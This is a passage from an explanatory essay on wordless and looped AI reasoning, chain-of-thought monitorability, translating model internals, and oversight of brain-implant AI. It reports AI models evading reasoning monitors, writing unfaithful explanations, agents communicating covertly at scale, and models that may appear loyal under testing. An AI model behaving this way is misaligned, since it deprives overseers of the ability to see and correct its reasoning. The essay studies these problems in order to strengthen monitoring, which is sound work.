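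The savings from looping are smaller than some reports suggest. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. But running 22 blocks twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different blocks once, and mainly saves memory. *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that Raschka summarises, compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, number of parameters and cache size. It estimated a saving of 6.8% to 18% in training. This comparison is fairer because neither design could do better simply by being larger. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two rounds because more rounds brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

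A third design passes a vector forward along with each written token. In an August 2026 experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, this shortened the written reasoning on a mathematics test without lowering accuracy, but the effect disappeared after the model was tuned to follow instructions. The design could mislead a monitor, because the text might look complete while the vectors carried other information. The experiment did not test whether the shorter text was a less faithful record of the model's reasoning.

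### Models that exchange internal states

AI agents that work together usually send each other text, but they could share their caches instead. For each token a model reads, every block stores two vectors in the cache, called a key and a value, for later use. A model that receives another's cache can use the other model's reading of a document without a summary.

*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a method for converting one model's cache and merging it with another's. Across a range of tasks and pairs of models, this worked better than sending text and was more efficient. LatentMAS, the method in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), lets a team of agents work together entirely through internal states, with no extra training. Its developers report higher accuracy, fewer tokens and faster output than with teams that communicate in text. In both cases, the people who invented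 the method also chose the tasks and produced the results.

*Cache-to-Cache* shows that a converter can translate between the different internal formats of AI models well enough to be useful. This bears on Bostrom's argument that brains cannot exchange files because each has its own format. But the converter's developers could run both models on as many identical texts as they liked, and two people, or a person and an AI, could never supply so many matched examples.

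The messages are also enormous. Suppose that a model has 32 blocks and that each key and each value contains 1,024 numbers of 16 bits. The cache for one token then takes up

32 × 2 × 1,024 × 16 ≈ 1 million bits

A 500-token message would be about 524 million bits as a cache, compared with at most 8,300 bits as text. Sending the cache is manageable inside a data centre, but it would take almost nine minutes over a brain link carrying 1 million bits per second, and there is no reason to think the brain could use any of it.

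A monitor would find no text to read between the agents, but it could give the cache to a separate copy of the receiving model and prompt that copy to describe the contents. The description might be incomplete, but the monitor could rephrase the question or compare answers from several copies. A person can't be copied this way, so a monitor could only ask the person what had arrived, and the stimulation experiments suggest that people can be wrong about where a wish or a mood came from.

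### A forecast and the reports about Astra

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, a fictional company adopts latent reasoning and a wordless memory in March 2027. Its researchers can then no longer follow the model's thinking just by reading it, so they have to ask the model for a summary or study the vectors with limited tools.

The real industry appeared to take a small step in this direction in September 2026. According to Kahn, The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Kahn's article also says that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer, which is not true in general. Raschka points out that a looped model can still write a full chain of thought, and that the extra rounds add computation before each token.

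OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in the company's latest models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka considers it highly likely that Astra uses looping but notes that Pachocki's statement doesn't confirm it. A model with up to twice as many ordinary blocks would also fit that description. Either way, Astra is far from the system in *AI 2027* because it still reasons in text.

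Several of the experts Kahn quotes were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Whether other companies go further depends largely on whether extra rounds improve large models enough to justify the added computation. If two or three rounds remain the best choice, models will still have to write down most of their reasoning on hard problems, but they may not have to if dozens of rounds prove worthwhile.

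### What monitors gain from written reasoning

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published a joint paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argued that models that "think" in human language give overseers a chance to notice an intention to misbehave. It described the method as imperfect and possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. Korbak later listed four threats to the method: a move to latent reasoning, a drift away from readable English, and the direct and indirect effects of optimising a model during training.

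If an AI deletes a file, the action alone doesn't show whether it was tidying up or destroying a record, but the reasoning it wrote just beforehand may. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

The text is not a complete record of the model's reasoning, though. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test in which researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave two models hints about the answers to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The problem may be smaller than these percentages suggest. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since found that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned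 in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

Researchers therefore measure "monitorability", or how well someone can detect particular features of a model's behaviour from what they can observe. Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three kinds of test in *Monitoring Monitorability*. One, the intervention test, changes something that affects the model's behaviour, as the hints did, and checks whether a monitor can detect the influence. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a simpler approach, in which a language model rates the text for legibility and coverage. Legible reasoning is easy to follow, and reasoning with good coverage includes every step a reader would need to reach the answer. "The loan is too risky, so refuse it" is legible, but its coverage is poor if the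 decision depended on six numbers it leaves out.

### The decline in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. The accompanying technical document called the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

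OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection. They show that Astra could evade a monitor under those conditions, not that it tries to do so in ordinary use. The company also reports that Astra behaved better overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. This is encouraging, but if the system that raised the flags relied on the written reasoning, some of the drop could come from reasoning that revealed less rather than from better behaviour.

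Raschka reports that OpenAI's document associates Astra's decline mostly with shorter and less informative reasoning, which is common in more capable models because they make fewer mistakes that need correcting. Pachocki likewise said that monitorability was getting worse for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. Astra's decline therefore shouldn't be attributed to wordless thinking.

A later study, with Pachocki among its authors, suggests that architecture has some effect on how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures this indirectly, by how well a model can reason without writing and how well it can control what it writes. Some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning, as did better prediction of text in the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning and training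 on text written by other models could increase control. The authors call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in its tests of unreleased models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better than its predecessor, Astra, at escaping this kind of monitoring in some tests.

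More text doesn't always help the monitor, either. In a UK AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The monitor may have accepted the other model's justifications, and the institute also warns that related models may share blind spots. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or the reason for the difference, so the result deserves caution. In other research, reading the text helped monitors catch problems they missed when they saw only the actions.

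Some of the decline may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. For example, suppose a model approves half of all requests and refuses the other half, so each decision carries one bit of information. If a reader of the reasoning can predict both approvals and refusals with 90% accuracy, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has supplied 0.53 bits. The researchers deliberately made the reasoning of three models less monitorable, then applied this training, which improved monitorability in all three.

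The method needs no monitor during training, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor. But text can predict an answer without explaining it. For example, "I will refuse" fully predicts a refusal but gives no reason for it. The text also became more relevant to the final answer in models the researchers had not damaged first, which suggests that the gain goes beyond such announcements.

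### Translating internal states into words

For models that don't write their reasoning down, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate that reasoning into text that a monitor can check. This can work only if words can at least approximately capture the first model's internal states.

Anthropic has found evidence that some AI models reason without words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) identifies a set of internal representations in Claude that the model can put into words. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) locates them in a band of the model's middle layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to the small part of brain activity that people can describe,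 control and use for deliberate reasoning.

Once the representation for "France" is active, for example, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked these representations, the model still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities. A monitor that could read these representations would therefore have access to material the model uses for difficult tasks, which is where a harmful plan would most likely form.

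The result is closer to Millidge's view that AI models do not develop intrinsically alien minds than to niplav's expectation of alien abstractions. But Claude learned from human text and still reasons in writing. Training a model for a long time to reason only in vectors would put less pressure on it to keep its concepts close to words. Much of what Claude does also happens outside these representations, so reading them would give only a partial translation. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who work on the theory that inspired the study, questioned Anthropic's researchers as the work developed. Their commentary is useful outside scrutiny, but it is not an independent replication.

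Anthropic has also trained models to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. In its "natural language autoencoders", one model writes a description of an activation vector and a second model tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must contain much of the information in the original.

This makes it possible to check a translation even though nobody can read the original. In the earlier example of a model that describes animals by size and danger, suppose the vector (3, 1) becomes "a large animal, not very dangerous". If the second model turns that description back into (2.9, 1.1), the translation lost little. If it produces (1, 3), the description was wrong or too vague.

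A good reconstruction does not prove that every word is true. The description might read "a large animal, not very dangerous, standing in the rain", and the second model might not use the part about rain. A researcher could delete the phrase and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Two models trained together might also use a word in a sense no human reader would expect. To check for this, a researcher could have an unrelated model paraphrase the description. If the words have their usual meanings, the paraphrase should work almost as well as the original.

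Researchers can also check a translation by changing the model's internal state and watching its behaviour. If a translator translates a vector as "France", replacing it with the vector for "Japan" should change the model's answer about the capital from Paris to Tokyo. If the answer stays the same, either the translation was wrong or the model wasn't using that vector. Such tests are stronger evidence than a plausible description because fluent output can still be wrong, as with the brain decoders.

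Researchers can calculate a translator's accuracy only when they know the right answer, for example because they trained a fact into the model. Accuracy on such facts may not carry over to thoughts that nobody planted. Even a translator with high accuracy can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a translator detects 95% of harmful plans and wrongly flags 1% of harmless states, and one state in 10,000 contains a harmful plan. Among a million states, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 9,999, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

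Looped models may allow a simpler kind of reading. The recurrent-depth model can stop once its next-token prediction no longer changes much between rounds, so a prediction is available after each round, and a monitor could log them all. If the most likely token changed from "approve" to "refuse" between the second round and the sixth, the log would show that the unwritten computation had changed the decision. It wouldn't show why, which a written chain of thought might have explained.

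All these methods require full access to the model, which is not available for a brain. Nobody can swap one of a person's concepts for another to see what they do next, and no implant records enough of a thought to rebuild it from a description. To follow the person's half of an exchange, a monitor would have to rely on existing decoders for brain recordings, which are error-prone.

### Too many words to read

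Even a perfect translation of a model's internal states can be too long for people to follow. The evaluation organisation METR investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to work separately, found a way to communicate. The agents wrote in words, so nobody had to translate their internal states, but about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files in just over five days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

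This averaged about nine items a minute, day and night. If each item contained 50 words, the total would be 3.5 million. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 29 eight-hour days to read them all. A team working in shifts could have kept up with the average rate, but each member would have seen only a fraction of the exchange.

Besides the messages, the investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They did this after the incident, when delays could no longer affect its outcome. A monitor meant to stop a harmful exchange between a person and an AI would have to find the important sentence during the exchange.

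## Brain implants in use, and proposed rules for monitoring them

Most brain implants in use today move a cursor or close a hand, and most of their users are volunteers in clinical trials. None produces anything like the 70,000 messages and files that METR's investigators had to search. But AI systems have begun to draft some users' sentences and share control of their movements, so designers and lawmakers already have to decide who may inspect what passes through a device.

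### People, devices and approvals

Fewer than 200 people have received an implanted BCI, according to *تدفق الاستثمارات على شريحة «قراءة الأفكار»*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times article by Peel, Bott and Cookson. Some of them had the implant only for a very short trial. Jason Knight, for example, had a flexible strip of electrodes from Precision Neuroscience on the surface of his brain for a few days around an operation to remove tumours.

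About 120 people in China have had a brain implant for more than a month and still have it, the Chinese trade site 科技区角 reports in *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). The figure comes from Hong Bo, chief scientist of the Lingang Laboratory, and covers several teams' patients.

| Device | People | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink's N1 | More than 30 (November 2026) | In trials |
| StairMed's implant | 42 | Not yet approved |
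| Beinao-1 | More than 40 | Trial enrolment complete, application planned for 2027 |
| Synchron's implant | 10 (November 2025) | In trials |
| Neuracle's NEO | 12 prescriptions since approval | Approved in China |

China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, cleared Neuracle's NEO implant for clinical use in March 2026. In *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, Chu calls it the first invasive system in the world to be cleared for this use. It reads brain signals and uses them to drive an air-powered glove, which helps people with a spinal cord injury in the neck to grasp objects.

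Neuralink announced on 25 November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a "pivotal" trial of its brain implant in people with ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A company needs this kind of trial before it can seek approval. The implant remains experimental (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*), and the company has not said how many people will take part or for how long.

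Neuralink's participants mostly use their implants to control computers. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays* (2026) collects the company's own figures. People without paralysis transmit 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, and several participants have reached that range. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. That is about 3 bits per second if English carries 1 bit per character. Neuralink reported a record of 11.32 bits per second in October 2026.

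These rates are close to the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister predicted for a link between Musk's brain and a computer. An implant with 1,024 electrodes has greatly benefited paralysed people by giving them roughly the speed of a healthy hand on a mouse, but nobody has yet used it to send intentions much faster than that.

### When an AI drafts the reply

Bradford Smith, Neuralink's first participant with ALS, can type using only brain signals. Typing is slow in a live conversation, so he has let Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, suggest replies. A computer speaks the replies in a copy of the voice he had before his illness. Smith said that when a friend wanted ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, he chose the chatbot's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots. Synchron tested a similar system with ChatGPT in 2024, and the user picked from several suggested answers.

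If a chatbot offers four drafts, the user's choice conveys at most 2 bits of information. A 20-word reply contains about 110 bits, so the user has supplied less than 2% of that information. That doesn't determine who the author is. An executive who signs a letter that an assistant wrote is still responsible for it if she read it and could have refused to sign. Smith can likewise read the suggestions, reject them all and type his own answer.

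But his choice depends on what the chatbot offers. If all four drafts accept an invitation, declining takes much more effort than accepting, and someone who tires easily may accept. The friend who hears the reply doesn't know about the other drafts.

ForkLog's *Neuralink Patient Plays World of Warcraft Using Mind Control* describes a March 2026 demonstration with Kenneth Shock, who also has ALS. The software turns his brain activity into words and speaks them in his original voice. The words start with Shock, but a listener could not tell from the sound alone whether a speaker had formed each word or chosen a chatbot's draft.

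AI systems also help implant users carry out actions. At a 2025 conference, Synchron showed a paralysed man controlling his smart home through an implant (Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany, 2025). A model decoded what he wanted, such as music or lights, and the system turned this into a series of actions without a separate command for each step.

In another 2025 study, Jonathan Kao's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave four people an AI "copilot" that inferred their goals and helped them steer. They wore EEG caps and had no implants. The one paralysed participant hit 3.9 times as many targets with a cursor when the copilot helped, and he needed its help to move blocks with a robotic arm.

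Suppose that such a system adds the two commands together, with a weight of 0.3 for the user and 0.7 for the copilot. If the user steers left (−1) and the copilot steers right (+1), the result is

0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × (+1) = +0.4

and the arm moves right. This is useful if the copilot has correctly identified the cup the user wants, but not if the user has just decided to leave the cup alone. A test that counts successful grasps would not detect the difference, because it assumes that the user wants every cup.

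Authorship can also shift from the user to the software without a copilot. A few weeks after the first Neuralink operation, some electrode threads pulled out of Noland Arbaugh's brain, and engineers rewrote the software to restore his control of the cursor, as Clubic recounts in *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that future models may fill in missing signals as sensors wear out. At some point, filling in signals would become inventing intentions the user never had. Regular tests using choices whose right answers only the user knows would help reveal when that happens.

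### What the companies hope to build

The companies describe ambitions that go far beyond these results. Neuralink lists a talk in which its president, DJ Seo, discusses a bridge between the human brain and AI. Musk's forecasts have often been too optimistic. In July 2024, he predicted a thousand patients by 2026, according to Clubic, but Neuralink had 21 participants at the end of January 2026.

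Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, announced in January 2026 that it wanted to connect biological and artificial intelligence. It plans to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound rather than electrodes in brain tissue. Conduit, a smaller start-up, wants to turn thoughts into text without surgery, and says it has collected about 10,000 hours of brain recordings to train its models. Hours of data don't measure accuracy, and the timing flaw that Jayalath and Parker Jones found shows how easily a decoder of this kind can score well for the wrong reason.

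Press reports sometimes describe the goal of brain implants as if current devices had already achieved it. *The Merge*, Vance's LIFE cover story, contrasts people who use AI through chat windows with Arbaugh, who would have it "fused right into his brain". The implant in the story reads signals in the motor cortex and sends them wirelessly to a computer. Arbaugh can use it to steer a cursor, but it doesn't put an AI in his brain.

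### Limits on what leaves the brain

Designers can limit what an AI learns by choosing where to place the electrodes. An implant in the motor cortex, for instance, would miss the neurons that tracked the blackjack player's card values. Doctors can check the position with a scan, so a rule on placement is easy to enforce. It would not keep all private thoughts from the AI, because electrodes in the motor cortex can pick up some inner speech. The rule also doesn't work for a scalp sensor, which records a mixture of signals from a wide area.

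A second measure is to decode the signals on the device and release only the commands. The imagined implant with 1,000 electrodes recorded 200 million bits per second, while a fast user sends about 10, so the device would release about one bit for every 20 million it records.

By contrast, Neuralink's participants have streamed more than 50,000 hours of neural data, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, and Arbaugh alone recorded more than 9,000. The company uses these recordings to train models that turn noisy signals into stable vectors. In one experiment, engineers transferred a model from one participant to another with 99% of its weights unchanged, and it outperformed the second participant's existing decoder.

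Such sharing spares patients a lot of calibration, so a strict ban on sending recordings would burden them. Neuralink's longer-term plan includes federated learning, in which each device trains on its own data and sends back only changes to the model. This would keep the recordings with the user, though researchers have shown that such changes can sometimes reveal facts about the data used to compute them.

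The output must also be narrow. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) tested vectors that a model trained for another task had produced from EEG recordings. A separate program identified whose brain a vector came from 48.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance. A device that sent these vectors would therefore reveal more than its stated purpose required, whereas a command such as "left" can carry much less additional information. The test used a public laboratory dataset and measured identity, which is far simpler than the content of a thought.

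Decoding on the device, even if perfect, would not protect the user from an AI running on the same device. An outside monitor would also receive only the commands, so it could not check whether the decoder had read them correctly.

The third measure requires the user to give a deliberate signal, such as the keyword that unlocked the inner-speech decoder, before the device sends anything. This keeps stray thoughts from being sent while the device is locked. It doesn't stop the AI from inferring information from a message the user meant to send, or protect recordings the company has already stored.

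### Limits on what enters the brain

A read-only device cannot stimulate the brain, so it cannot insert sensations, moods or wishes. An inspector would need to confirm that the hardware lacks stimulation circuits, because a software setting can be changed quickly. A 2021 paper listed by Neuralink describes a chip that can record and stimulate through 1,024 electrodes. CorTec, a German company, has used a single implant to stimulate a stroke patient's brain during his recovery and to let him control a computer. Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, quotes CorTec's chief executive, who believes this is the first time the same hardware has done both.

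A read-only rule would not stop a device from influencing its user through sight or hearing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention two headbands, from Earable and Elemind, that monitor brain waves during sleep and respond with sound, so neither needs electrodes to affect the brain.

Another rule would require an AI to put everything it tells the person into ordinary language. The link Seo described would already comply, because it gives spoken answers through earphones. The rule would exclude the wordless ideas that premise 3 is about.

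The loss of speed would probably be small for ideas, since people can't take in language or anything else much faster than they read. But it would be intolerable for movement, because a person with a robotic hand needs to feel a glass slipping straight away, and a sentence about the glass would arrive too late. The rule could therefore exempt simple touch and position signals, limited to a fixed list of permitted patterns.

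Plain language also has limits as a safeguard. A transcript can contain a lie, a biased selection of drafts or a code that only another AI would recognise. To judge the words, a monitor would need information about the situation, such as who benefits if an inspection is postponed.

### Logs, translators and certificates

A log lets an investigator find out what happened. For Smith's conversations, it would need to include the drafts the chatbot offered, the one he chose and the software version. For a robotic arm that a user and a copilot control together, it would need to include the commands from both.

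Such a log is small. Tesla Mag reports that one of Neuralink's participants uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. At 10 bits per second, his commands over 17 hours would fill about 77 kilobytes, and the chatbot's drafts would add little. The raw signals from the imagined implant would fill about 1.5 terabytes over the same period.

The smaller log would often be enough to show that an AI had steered someone, but it could not show whether the decoder had misread the person. An investigator would need raw signals for that, perhaps a short sample from each day. Somebody would also have to check the log as it grows to catch a problem in time to prevent it. If the company that made the device keeps the only copy, outsiders have to trust the company not to alter it.

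An independent translator with access to the raw signals could decode the same activity as a check on the manufacturer's translator. Disagreement between the two would be a useful warning, but agreement would be weaker evidence because both may have learned from the same recordings or may rely on similar language models. The person with the implant would also have to help train the second translator, and its errors would cause false alarms, as with the translators for AI models.

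Regulators might prefer a mathematical guarantee to all this checking. Bindra shows how little a guarantee can mean if it covers the wrong property. The certificate in his tests limits how far a decoder's output can move when its input changes slightly:

change in output ≤ L × ε

Here ε is the size of the change in the input and L is a number calculated from the decoder. If L is 100 and ε is 0.25, the output may move by up to 25. If "left" scores only 2 points more than "right", a permitted change can easily turn one command into the other. The certificate would still be valid, because it does not guarantee that the command will stay the same.

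In the tests, deliberately chosen changes of size 0.25 reduced one EEG decoder's accuracy by 25.7%, while the certificate remained valid for all nine people. Two older types of decoder had the same problem. The attack depends on the demanding assumption that someone can alter the signal this precisely, but the result shows that a regulator should test the commands themselves.

The BCI Pioneers Coalition, a group of trial participants, has published recommendations, which Minfin's *«Обула и забыла»* (2026) summarises. The coalition accepts some confidentiality to protect trade secrets, but says that no agreement should stop participants from reporting a safety problem or talking to doctors, lawyers and regulators. It also wants researchers to settle in advance who will maintain an implant after a trial ends, and proposes a reserve fund to pay for its removal.

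These demands matter for oversight as well as fairness, because somebody who speaks through an implant may keep quiet about a fault if they fear losing the device. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention an Australian woman with epilepsy who had an implant that predicted seizures. Doctors removed it after its maker collapsed, which she called "taking away a part of me". Even users without that fear can report only the faults they notice.

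### A duty of loyalty for brain-reading AI

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose treating an AI that interprets brain data as a fiduciary. The law gives this role to people such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, who hold power over someone who can't easily check their work. A user can't see how the AI interpreted their brain signals, and the AI may act within milliseconds. It would therefore owe the user loyalty, care and confidentiality.

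The design uses two models. A base model decodes the brain signals and proposes an action or a transfer of data. A separate guardian model checks the proposal against written rules, then allows, blocks or redirects it. For example, if the base model detected that a user was tired and proposed an advertisement for a sponsor's coffee, the guardian should block the advertisement because it serves the sponsor.

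The guardian would also have to handle the early signals that precede a conscious decision. Under the proposal, a robotic arm could use these signals to prepare a faster response, but could not start to move until the user consciously intended it. Someone like Nancy Smith could still change her mind about the next note. This requires a reliable way to tell the early signals from those of conscious intention, which is hard because the moment of awareness is difficult to measure.

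Experts would train the guardian by rating its decisions in simulated cases. Because a model might learn to look loyal during these tests and behave differently later, and a company under financial pressure could weaken the rules, the proposal adds outside review boards, continuous monitoring and legal duties that users could enforce in court. The proposal also describes a hardware risk. A device may contain chips from many suppliers, and one compromised part could copy a user's data or bias the output.

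Using two models is sensible because it gives inspectors one place to check every proposed action. But it works only as well as the guardian can interpret those actions. If the base model sent a wordless signal to the brain, the signal would have to be translated before the guardian could evaluate it.

Loyalty to the user is also different from oversight on behalf of everyone else. If a user and their AI planned a fraud together, a guardian model that kept everything confidential would keep the plan secret. Doctors and lawyers face the same conflict, and many countries' laws make exceptions to confidentiality when someone is in danger. A guardian model would need similar exceptions, and someone other than the user would have to write them.

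### Inspection and mental privacy

Any complete record of an exchange between a person and an AI includes what the person communicated. The raw brain signals might also contain inner speech that today's decoders cannot read but better ones could recover years later. A monitor with access to the full record would protect the person from the AI, but it could also expose the person's private thoughts to the monitor.

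One compromise would let the monitor see everything the AI sent to the person, while the person's own signals stayed encrypted. Monitoring the AI's side would reveal lies, biased drafts and any stimulation outside the permitted list. Decrypting the person's signals would require their consent or, after a serious incident, a court order.

It would miss influence that depends on timing, such as a request for approval that arrives when the overseer is tired. To address this, the device could record which readings the AI used but not their values. If the log showed that the AI checked for tiredness before every request, that would be suspicious even if nobody knew how tired the overseer had been.

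How much inspection is reasonable also depends on why the person has the device. Burns is examining whether BCIs for overseers of advanced AI could be technically and economically feasible within five years, and plans to write a research roadmap. He has reported no results so far. People who took such a job could agree to be recorded during working hours, as airline pilots accept a cockpit voice recorder, and take the device off or switch it off when they went home.

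People who speak through an implant cannot stop using it without losing their voice, and constantly inspecting the device would be like wiretapping every conversation they have with their family. It is better for these users to keep their own limited logs, even though outsiders would then detect fewer problems.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that brain data varies in sensitivity. They argue that a low-resolution EEG recording may reveal little more than other personal data, so strict rules for all brain data could hinder useful research. The argument has merit, but what a recording reveals depends on the software available to read it, as the identification test with EEG vectors shows. Rules based on what today's software can decode would need regular revision.

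### The law on brain data and on influence

Most existing rules concern what a device takes from a person. Few deal with what an AI sends back.

| Rule | Force | The person's brain data | What an AI sends to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution (amended 2021) | Binding | Protects brain activity and information derived from it | Protects mental integrity in general terms |
| Laws in Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut | Binding | Regulate its collection, use or sharing | No specific rule |
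| MIND Act (United States) | Bill | Would order a study | No ban |
| UNESCO recommendation (2025) | Not binding | Calls for consent and mental privacy | Calls for rules on products that influence behaviour |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Leaves it mainly to data protection law | Bans some harmful manipulation |

Chile's Supreme Court applied the country's constitutional protection in 2023, when it ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator, through a consumer headset. That case was about data, but the constitution's reference to mental integrity might also help someone manipulated by a device.

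The American state laws differ in scope. California's covers measurements of the central and peripheral nervous systems, so it reaches some wristbands that record nerve and muscle signals. Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system. Colorado's definition applies to data that a company uses or intends to use to identify someone, so it could leave out data from a device that reads moods without identifying the user.

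The MIND Act, which three senators introduced in September 2025, would require the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies handle neural data and recommend a national framework. It would not itself forbid anything. UNESCO's member states adopted their recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025, and each government decides how to follow it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that privacy laws of this kind control the exposure of data but do not prevent subtle nudges. A company could obtain valid consent, store every recording safely and still use its AI to influence the user.

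The EU AI Act comes closest to filling this gap. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. A recital, or explanatory passage, in the Act says machine-brain interfaces could make such manipulation easier because they give more control over the stimuli that reach a person. It also says the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, so ordinary deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease can continue.

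The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. If a minister's AI made her feel slightly less worried about postponing an inspection, the first two conditions would be hard to prove, and the third might depend on what the inspectors would have found.

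A regulator would need to know what the AI sent, what it had read from her beforehand and what she would have decided without it. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, many medical devices that use AI will have to keep automatic logs, but those logs won't have to record an exchange in words that an outsider could read.
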